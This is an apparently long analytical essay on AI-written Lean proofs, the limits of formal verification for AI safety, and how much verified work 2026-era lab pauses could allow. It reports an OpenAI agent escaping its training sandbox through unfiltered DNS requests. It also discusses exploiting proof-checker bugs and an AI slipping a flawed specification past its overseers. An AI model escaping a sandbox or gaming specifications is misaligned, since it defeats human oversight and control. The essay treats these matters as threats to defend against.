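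According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), the Kepler proof took about 20 work-years. That is 25,000 lines per work-year. At that pace, people would need 520 work-years to write the 13 million lines of the AI's Fermat proof. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because its proofs are wordy. Hales mentions one that was later pruned from 500,000 lines to 200,000. If the Fermat proof could be cut by the same proportion, people would still have needed about 200 work-years to write it.

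*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. AI theorem proving does not always need a laboratory's budget. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three ordinary Claude subscriptions to produce a computer-checked proof of a classic theorem about sums of three primes.

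### Why nobody has to trust the author

A Lean proof is a chain of small steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a rule from a fixed list. A program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel is small enough for experts to inspect, and other people can write their own checkers and run the same proof through them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) counts 36 such checkers. The result of the check therefore doesn't depend on whether a Fields medallist, an honest AI or a dishonest one wrote the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to let an untrusted AI search for proofs relies on this.

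The Riemann proof tested the method severely because no person could have refereed it. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof: whether the Lean statement matches the theorem that people care about, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not a lookalike, and whether the checkers accept the proof. Volunteers answered all four within about a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that its theorem was identical to Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted. Several checkers then accepted the proof, working from an inert copy so that malicious code in the original could not interfere. One of them took less than 28 minutes,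 according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), whereas refereeing the proof of the Kepler conjecture had taken years.

Checkers can have bugs, and many surfaced in 2026 because AI models had become good at finding them. The security firm Trail of Bits exploited one of these bugs to make Lean display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. Lean had two methods for extracting part of a text. Given an extremely distant position, one returned nothing and the other returned the entire text. Lean could therefore "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from a contradiction. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) points out that the kernel was not at fault. The proof relied on trusting Lean's compiler as an extra assumption, which a standard command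 would reveal by listing every assumption the proof uses. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days.

An AI trying to get a false safety proof accepted would look for bugs of this kind. Breitner has not seen an agent exploit one unless asked to, but he was concerned enough to build con-leche, a checker with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and Gödel showed that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Hardly any mathematician worries about this one. Proof checking is close to a solved problem compared with everything else that can go wrong in a safety guarantee.

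### A true theorem that proves the wrong thing

Buzzard gives an example of a bad statement, Fermat's Last Theorem written in Lean as the claim that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. It looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody will ever prove it, so the mistake will come to light.

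A mistake in the other direction is much more dangerous. Suppose engineers want a guarantee that an AI agent never spends more than its budget. They decide to prove that the money left over is never negative, and write

`theorem never_overspends (budget spent : Nat) : budget - spent ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _`

Lean accepts this at once. The theorem is true, and all 36 checkers would accept it. But natural numbers in Lean have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero. If the budget is 100 and the agent spends 500, Lean calculates 100 − 500 = 0, and 0 is at least 0. The proof uses nothing about the agent's behaviour, so the theorem holds for any agent, including one that empties the account.

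The engineers should have written `spent ≤ budget`, which is false when the agent spends 500 on a budget of 100 and would have forced them to prove something about the agent. A Lean expert would spot the mistake quickly. But the corrected theorem might still be the wrong one, because an agent can stay within its budget and spend the money on stolen passwords. Someone has to notice that the property is not what the engineers wanted, and knowing Lean doesn't help with that.

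The example is one line long, but real statements rest on many layers of definitions. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib just to *state* the problem. Axiom's classification theorem relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote, and when Buzzard looked into it in November, he had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Of 290 results that OpenAI released in October with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. All of these cases concern objects that mathematicians defined exactly long ago, while "harm" and "the user's interests" have no such definitions to copy.

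Buzzard remarks that the best evidence for Axiom's definitions is that the proof went through. This is a good argument for the classification, because mathematicians knew what the answer should be, and a slip in the definition of one exotic group would probably have made the theorem false and the proof impossible. The argument fails for safety guarantees, and may even reverse, because the theorem usually becomes easier to prove if the specification omits a kind of harm or the world model omits a way for the system to act. A team that got its proof sooner than it expected would have some reason to suspect such an omission.

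### How much time does faster proving save?

Suppose a guarantee would take ten years of work, of which a share *p* goes on finding and checking proofs. If AI makes that part *s* times faster, the project takes

10 × (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) years.

With *s* = 100 and *p* = 90%, this is about 13 months. With *p* = 30%, it is still seven years, and even infinitely fast proving would hardly shorten it. The value of *p* matters far more than further improvement in the provers.

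One user's experience suggests how low *p* can be. The writer dynomight estimated in October that AI made "doing math" only about 50% more productive overall, even though it could do in minutes some work that used to take hours. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) explains that coming up with ideas for theorems, reorganising the results and understanding them still takes time. If the automated steps now take almost no time, a 50% gain means they used to take about a third of the total. This is one person's guess about ordinary mathematics, and dynomight expects better ways of working to bring larger gains.

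*p* is probably high for ordinary software, so verified software is the part of the plan that AI helps most. Engineers have long had automatic solvers for simple logical questions. Amazon's cloud service runs them a billion times a day to check who can open stored files, according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. More complicated questions needed tools like Lean, which were so hard to use that one computer scientist wrote in 2006 of having "rarely felt as stupid and frustrated". Claude can now do much of the work of using these tools.

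Breitner's own project shows the change in pace. He began on 30 July by asking Claude to build a different kind of checker, abandoned that design after some weeks, and had con-leche ready when the Riemann proof appeared on 20 November. A separate effort to verify another Lean checker had been running for years, and Breitner repeats a rumour that AI has now finished its missing theory. Both cases suggest that the software projects ARIA is funding could move faster than their plans assume, although an operating system might not go as smoothly, because a proof checker is a small program with an unusually clear specification.

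In alignment theory, AI has so far helped with foundations. For example, Resolution's agents wrote a checked proof of the 1960s theorem behind singular learning theory. More of this should follow, since Levine's list of open problems contains many exact questions. One is what limit on proof length lets two FairBots cooperate, which an AI might settle in an afternoon. But the exact questions in alignment theory are mostly about idealised agents, so answering them quickly would make chatbots safer only if somebody also worked out how the answers apply to trained networks.

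### What is left for elite mathematicians?

Dan Abramov, who calls himself a "math noob", spent a month of his free time last summer getting AI models to prove a conjecture about infinite and infinitesimal numbers that John Conway had posed 50 years earlier. In *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture* (2026), he says the absurdity of solving a problem without understanding it appealed to him. He needed experts only to check whether the conjecture was stated correctly, and for that he asked people who knew both Lean and the subject.

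If that is typical, most of Colbourn's case for paying Fields medallists $5 million each to prove theorems no longer holds. There is still a case for paying people to choose definitions and judge whether a theorem matters for safety, but some evidence suggests that AI will soon do this too.

Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This matters because finding a counterexample is closer to a clever search than to building a theory, while a safety guarantee needs an argument that covers every case. The recent results therefore show that AI can produce arguments of the right kind. They don't show that it can pose the right questions, because people had already stated every problem on the list and thought it worth solving.

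*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) is a more direct challenge because it measures judgement. Sherburn gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best expert on each task with 2.3 times less computing, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. The uncertainty in that advantage is wide (1.15 to 4.37 times), but it has been doubling about every three months since December 2025. Sherburn found no such acceleration in the models' final scores.

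That result weakens the idea that only people have taste. But TasteVal gave the model a fixed problem and a score to improve, and choosing the problem is the part of taste that a safety project most needs. Two other studies tested that part. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. On 92 pairs where experienced researchers had strong views, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, while other researchers would agree an estimated 77% of the time. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tries out of 20, so the model's score was barely distinguishable from chance. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the political scientist had, but mostly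 failed to pick better questions.

For now, AI is better at answering questions than at choosing them, so elite mathematicians would be most useful as critics and writers of definitions. It would be rash to plan a ten-year career around that division of work. The TASTE result dates from August, and newer models have appeared since. In the Fermat project, Claude's agents also wrote the intermediate definitions and checked one another's, although they took their targets from textbooks. And the experts' own judgement is an unreliable standard, since humans scored 77% on pairs chosen because researchers agreed about them.

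### Does anyone have to understand the proof?

Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to make the proof of the Riemann hypothesis readable to people. The attempt passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". People now know that the hypothesis is true but can't yet follow why.

This is what the 25 Fields medallists had warned about in September. In the declaration that Tao published, they describe problem-solving as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and fear that mass-producing "true/false" verdicts could destroy the conditions that produce new ideas. More than 7,000 people signed it within a week. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other leading figures in formalization support the goal in the title but expect that a careless rush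 would do "lasting damage". A team facing the end of a pause would be under pressure to rush in this way.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, says he thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they don't fully understand, including the classification of finite simple groups. In his view, building on machine-made proofs extends their toolkit, and understanding is "in some sense, a luxury".

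Nguyen is right about the proof of a safety guarantee. If a theorem really did establish that a system cannot cause a catastrophe, nobody should reject it because the proof is ugly. But people do need to understand the statement, as the budget example shows, and that is harder to separate from understanding the proof than his reply suggests. People usually discover that a definition is wrong by working through proofs that use it and noticing that a step is suspiciously easy or an assumption is never used. This is how Hilbert's group and the early cryptographers learned what they had meant to say. When an AI produces 17 million lines overnight, nobody will notice these signs without deliberately looking for them.

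### When the AI also writes the statement

Few people would have the patience to write thousands of lines of definitions for a world model, so a rushed project would ask an AI to write them. The kernel would then offer no protection against a flawed specification. A model trying to escape control could supply a specification with a gap in it, along with a flawless proof. This could also happen without bad intent, because training a model to get proofs accepted rewards it for choosing statements that are easy to prove, such as the budget theorem.

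Two kinds of checks can partly remedy this. Before anyone tries to prove a system safe, they can use Lean to confirm that the specification *rejects* a list of known disasters. The budget theorem would fail this test because it accepts an agent that spends 500 from a budget of 100. Two teams could also write the definitions separately, with different AI models, and then try to prove that the two versions agree. These checks take little work now that proofs do, and they would catch a lot of ordinary mistakes. But they cover only the disasters that somebody thought to list, so the specification still needs testing, which the proof was supposed to make unnecessary. For the Riemann hypothesis, comparing the statement with Mathlib's was enough because experts had already agreed on one. Sutherland could even run his checks with Claude Code, a product of the company whose model had written the proof,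 because others could repeat them with different software, whereas nobody can repeat an AI's opinion that a definition of harm is complete in that way.

The new provers also affect how much time there is. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky says the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which includes building better AI. Without a pause, the advance that speeds up safety proofs also speeds up development of the systems they are meant to cover. During a pause, mathematicians could keep using existing models as provers, but they would need the companies' cooperation, because Anthropic used unreleased internal models for both Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis.

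## What could be finished in weeks, a year or ten years?

So far, AI companies have paused only part of their work, for days or weeks at a time. That is long enough to close a security hole or to have AI check a known proof. Building a small piece of verified software would probably take most of a year, even with AI provers. No past project gives a basis for estimating how long a guarantee about a frontier model would take.

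### The pauses of 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent found a way out of its sandbox, the sealed environment where the company was training it. The agent's task was to look up information, but it could not reach a search engine directly. The sandbox did not properly filter requests to DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and the agent used them to contact a public chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, says that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later.

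OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them and running them with tools. ChatGPT and the paid service for software developers continued as usual. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It resumed on 1 October, after blocking the DNS route in two places. In November it reported that its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

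This was OpenAI's second pause in three months. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that an unreleased model had also escaped its sandbox before the first pause, and that the company moved resources to safety work. Both pauses had a narrow purpose that engineers could achieve quickly. The September pause lasted 11 days, which is how long Claude's agents took to check Fermat's Last Theorem, but far too short a time to develop a new theory.

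Anthropic's pause is longer but halts less of its work. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Anthropic wants the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller-scale research continues, and customers can still use all the current models.

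The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland suspects that this is slightly too low. The effect is presumably so small because researchers keep finding better methods in small experiments, so the January run will start late but learn faster. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress that nobody can check yet, but the reasoning behind it matters for any plan to use a pause. By this estimate, mathematicians who need to finish before dangerous systems exist would gain two or three days, not six weeks.

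Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop stronger ones. Lifland expects this to matter more, if the company keeps it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), a critic of the company, compares the wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

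### Six months, or decades

The open letter of March 2023 called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Companies would have used the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts could audit. Other AI research would have continued, with more work on making existing systems accurate and easy to interpret. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading company announced a pause in response.

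MIRI, the nonprofit that gave up mathematical research for policy, has drafted an international agreement for a halt that could last for decades. Governments would stop the training of more capable systems worldwide, restrict research that leads towards them and track AI chips. People could keep using existing models. MIRI argues that alignment is probably difficult and that experts disagree about how difficult, so governments should prepare for a long halt and can end it early if things go well. It thinks a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

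One reader objected that the draft blurs the claim that the world *needs* decades with the claim that it *might* need them. The objection is correct, and MIRI can defend only the weaker claim. Governments could make a long halt possible without knowing how long the research will take, just as people insure a house without predicting a fire, but this argument doesn't give mathematicians a schedule.

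Lifland's group also wants many years. It does not believe that anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI does much of the research. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than the time it thinks this will take, the group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

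### Hassabis's objection

Demis Hassabis, who had imagined assembling the great minds during a pause, refused to sign the 2023 letter. He later explained that only the signatories would have stopped, that nobody would have monitored them, and that a pause has to include China. He thought a long moratorium could be even worse, because chips and data centres would keep improving. When a ten-year moratorium ended, he expected, a gifted programmer in a garage would own a computer as powerful as one of today's data centres. The world would then depend on "random actors" instead of the few companies now in the lead, which at least know each other.

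Suppose that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, roughly the trend of recent decades. It would then rise by about 19% in a six-month pause, which hardly matters, and 32-fold in ten years. Matching today's 100,000-chip data centre with a single chip would take almost 17 doublings, or about 33 years, so the garage is an exaggeration. But a 32-fold fall in price would still let many more companies and governments train today's largest models, and their number would grow much faster if researchers also kept inventing more efficient methods. A long halt therefore has to cover research on algorithms as well as training, as MIRI's draft does.

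He objects to a short pause because the wrong people would stop, not because of chips. This objection applies equally to the pause he described in 2022.

Another opponent of pausing, wolajacy (2026), predicts nearly the opposite in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, arguing that a pause would frighten investors and cause an "AI winter", a long period of little funding after which the field would be hard to restart. wolajacy thinks this would be a disaster, since humanity might never build superintelligence. The two predictions can't both be entirely right, because companies that stop buying AI chips also stop paying for the development of better ones. If wolajacy is right, mathematicians would get far more time than the pause itself provides, but with less money and fewer computers.

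### Irving's plan

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the startup Resolution, suggests in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a leading laboratory pause on its own. It would stop all its frontier training runs, and perhaps also its smaller experiments aimed at making AI more capable. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals. Staff would move to alignment and to products, so the company would keep both its people and its income. If other companies did not follow, it would start training again.

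This version suits the mathematicians best. The companies own the AI provers and large models, and a group like MAISI's 30 visiting professors would need people who know how those systems work. Parts of the plan have already happened. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from capability work to alignment and related projects. It had earlier moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability.

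Nobody knows beforehand how long such a pause will last. Irving concedes that the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were following, and that companies don't usually act on such evidence. The company might resume development after two months, leaving a mathematician who had taken a year's leave with no engineers to work with for the other ten.

Irving was answering the writer Scott Alexander, who supports a global pause but opposes relying on individual companies to stop, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander wants to keep a "plan C" open. As *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes it, the more careful companies build very powerful AI as fast as they can, then use their lead to make it safer before they release it, so the pause comes after the dangerous system exists. *Contra Scott on SURA* objects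 that this amounts to racing to win.

The time needed depends partly on how hard alignment is, and experts disagree sharply about that. In an August debate that gustaf (2026) published in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions. Irving signalled strong disagreement. If Irving is right, one company's pause could matter a great deal, but on Yudkowsky's view even MIRI's decades might not be enough.

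| Pause | Length | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days | Training and evaluation of its newest models, and running them with tools | ChatGPT and the service for developers |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | At least six weeks | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research and current models |
| Open letter, March 2023 | At least six months | Training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Other AI research |
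| Irving's plan | Until it is clear whether rivals follow | One company's frontier training, and perhaps smaller capability experiments | Alignment research and products |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Possibly decades | Training of more capable systems everywhere, and research towards them | Use of existing models |

### Does safety research need new models to study?

Plan C's one real attraction is that researchers could examine the system they are worried about. Another reader of MIRI's draft similarly argued that research takes more than time, and that smarter AI systems are useful both as assistants and as objects of study. A ban that froze the models would therefore slow the safety work too. A third reader replied that companies would already have reached the limit of what was safe by the time any treaty took effect, and that existing models could support years of work.

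People do learn things from new models. OpenAI would not have learned that an agent would try DNS without training one capable of trying it. Specialists also value this kind of knowledge. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 of them to rate areas of AI safety and security research, and they gave the highest rating to the study of how abilities emerge as models grow, which requires models of different sizes.

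During a pause, existing models would give mathematicians more than enough to prove, because verifiers still struggle with networks far smaller than today's chatbots. The danger is that mathematicians would base their definitions on the failures of 2026 models and miss behavior that appears only in later models.

Paul Christiano, who runs ARC and recently joined OpenAI's board, would tie a pause to a condition instead of a date. He wants the laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets from theft, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through its development, and the laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw it going wrong. Christiano estimates a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will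 exist within a year. He thinks no current approach to alignment has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. Engineers at least know how to work on securing the weights, and proofs have helped with that problem before.

### How much work verified software took

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system core that never lets a program change memory without permission. In 2009, a team in Australia finished the main proof, which shows that the code does what its specification requires. The code is about 8,700 lines of C and the proof is about 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

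The proof took about 20 person-years. Nine of those went into reusable tools and methods, and the team estimated that a similar proof for a second operating-system core would take six. Designing and writing the program had taken only about two. The team had found 16 faults in the code through testing and early use, and then found another 144 during the proof.

Even for an operating system, the weak point was the proof's model of the system's surroundings. The team said the proof assumed that the hardware worked, that a few hundred lines of low-level code were right, and that the compiler, which translates C into instructions for the chip, made no mistakes. In 2018 researchers published two attacks, Meltdown and Spectre, that steal secrets by measuring tiny differences in how long a processor takes. seL4's proofs remained valid, but they did not cover timing, so they gave no protection against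 these attacks.

CompCert removes one of those assumptions. It is a C compiler, built by the computer scientist Xavier Leroy and colleagues, with a proof that the translated program behaves as the original does. By 2009 the work had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of code for the proof assistant Coq. Two years later, a group at the University of Utah tested it and other compilers with millions of random programs. They found hundreds of bugs in the other compilers. The few they found in CompCert were all in parts that the proof did not cover, even after six years of computing time.

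DARPA combined such components in a programme called HACMS, which began in 2012. At the start, professional hackers easily took control of the programme's small drone. Engineers then rebuilt the software of that drone and of Boeing's Little Bird helicopter. They verified the most important parts and used seL4 to isolate the rest, such as the camera software. In 2015 the hackers had six weeks and far more access than a real attacker would, but they could not break out of the part of the helicopter's computer where they started. The programme took about three years to get from the start of funding to a convincing test, and much of the underlying proof was finished before it began.

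### The same work with AI provers

Suppose that during a pause a company wants to build a gateway that controls everything entering and leaving a sandbox like OpenAI's. The specification might be that data can leave only to an address on an approved list. How long this takes depends on six assumptions.

| Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|
| The gateway is about as large and as self-contained as seL4 | Chosen for the example |
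| The proof would take people six person-years | The seL4 team's estimate for a second system |
| AI does that part 100 times faster than one person | A guess; the gain on Fermat's Last Theorem was much larger, but the agents had a published plan to follow |
| Design, specification and programming take two person-years, with no help from AI | seL4's figure, and probably too pessimistic |
| Four people can share that work equally | A guess |
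| Hackers then attack the gateway for six weeks | The length of the HACMS test |

Six years divided by 100 is about three weeks. Two person-years shared among four people is six months. With the attack test, the total is

3 + 26 + 6 = 35 weeks,

or about eight months. If AI also halved the design work, the total would fall to 22 weeks, just inside a six-month pause. If AI made the proof only ten times faster, the proof alone would take 31 weeks and the whole project 63. An AI that was 1,000 times faster than a person would save less than three weeks compared with one that was 100 times faster. Better provers have almost stopped mattering for a job of this size, and the result now depends mostly on how fast people can decide what the gateway should do.

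The estimate also assumes that nobody overlooks anything. If the designers had defined the gateway's job as filtering web traffic, they could have proved that it did that job perfectly, and OpenAI's agent would still have got out through DNS. The hackers' six weeks are meant to catch such omissions, and they would be the worst part of the schedule to cut.

Larger systems are much harder to verify. Researchers who studied the seL4 proofs found that a proof's length grows roughly with the square of the length of the statement it proves, so a statement ten times longer could need a proof 100 times longer. Linux, the operating system on most servers, has about 40 million lines of code, more than 4,000 times as many as seL4. The only realistic option for a one-year pause is to do what HACMS did, which is to verify a small core and isolate everything else.

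### Sorting the products by time

**Within weeks**, a team could prove narrow limits on short answers. The BEAVER verifier needs about two minutes per prompt, so one machine could check 7,920 prompts in an 11-day pause. If it proved them all safe, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 2,600 prompts in the collection was unsafe, since (1 − 1/2,600)⁷⁹²⁰ is just under 0.05. That would be a real improvement on ordinary testing, but BEAVER's standard for "safe" is weak and covers only short replies to prompts that no attacker chose. There is no past case from which to estimate when a team could prove limits that cover long answers or every possible prompt.

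AI could also settle many of the exact questions alignment theorists have already written down, but the answers would probably not make anyone safer within the same pause.

**Within a year**, a company could have a few verified components like the gateway, built in parallel by separate teams. This is the best-supported of these estimates, because seL4, CompCert and HACMS show that the method works and how much work it takes. A year is also enough for some definitions and impossibility theorems, though nobody can choose which ones. Wald needed about a month for his method of inspection, while Hilbert's group spent ten years on an equally exact question.

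A first definition is also rarely the right one. Cryptographers took about eight years to extend their 1982 definition to attackers who tamper with messages. AI provers might shorten this, because a team could propose a definition and, the same day, use the AI to look for an absurd system that satisfies it. This is plausible but has no track record. Mathematicians might produce a useful definition of one kind of safety in a year, and they would have a fair chance of finding its flaws within ten.

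Proofs that depend on understanding what happens inside a network probably belong with the longer projects. In a survey, O'Brien and colleagues asked whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress in each research area. Respondents rated eight areas as highly important but out of reach on that scale. These included working out how networks reason and eliciting latent knowledge, the problem behind ARC's diamond puzzle. Most of the others involved practical security, such as controlling access to a model's weights. The survey is weak evidence, because only a handful of people rated most areas and they answered before AI could write long proofs. AI provers have since made the security work look more achievable, but Anthropic's retreat from full explanations suggests they have done less to help researchers understand networks.

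**A guarantee for a frontier model** does not belong in any of the three periods. Ten years was enough to turn some clear ideas into reliable tools, such as those for verifying operating systems, but in those cases somebody could say at the start what the proof had to establish. Even Dalrymple's original plan, which ARIA has since cut back, allowed up to 15 years. According to Patel, Christiano hopes that AI systems will work out how to align their successors while improving themselves. AI could do this sooner than anyone expects, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis, but that problem had been stated exactly since 1859.

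| Product | Placing | Evidence | Does a past case support the date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on short answers to given prompts | Weeks | BEAVER's results on models with up to 70 billion parameters | Yes |
| Limits on long answers or all prompts | Unknown | None | No |
| A small verified component | Five months to just over a year | seL4, CompCert and HACMS, adjusted for AI provers | Yes for the method, partly for the speed |
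| A first definition or an impossibility theorem | Perhaps a year, but nobody can choose which | Wald, Gödel and the early cryptographers | Only for questions that someone had already posed well |
| A definition that has survived attack | About ten years | Encryption, from 1982 to about 1990 | One field, with a far simpler subject |
| A safety guarantee for a frontier model | Unknown | None | No |
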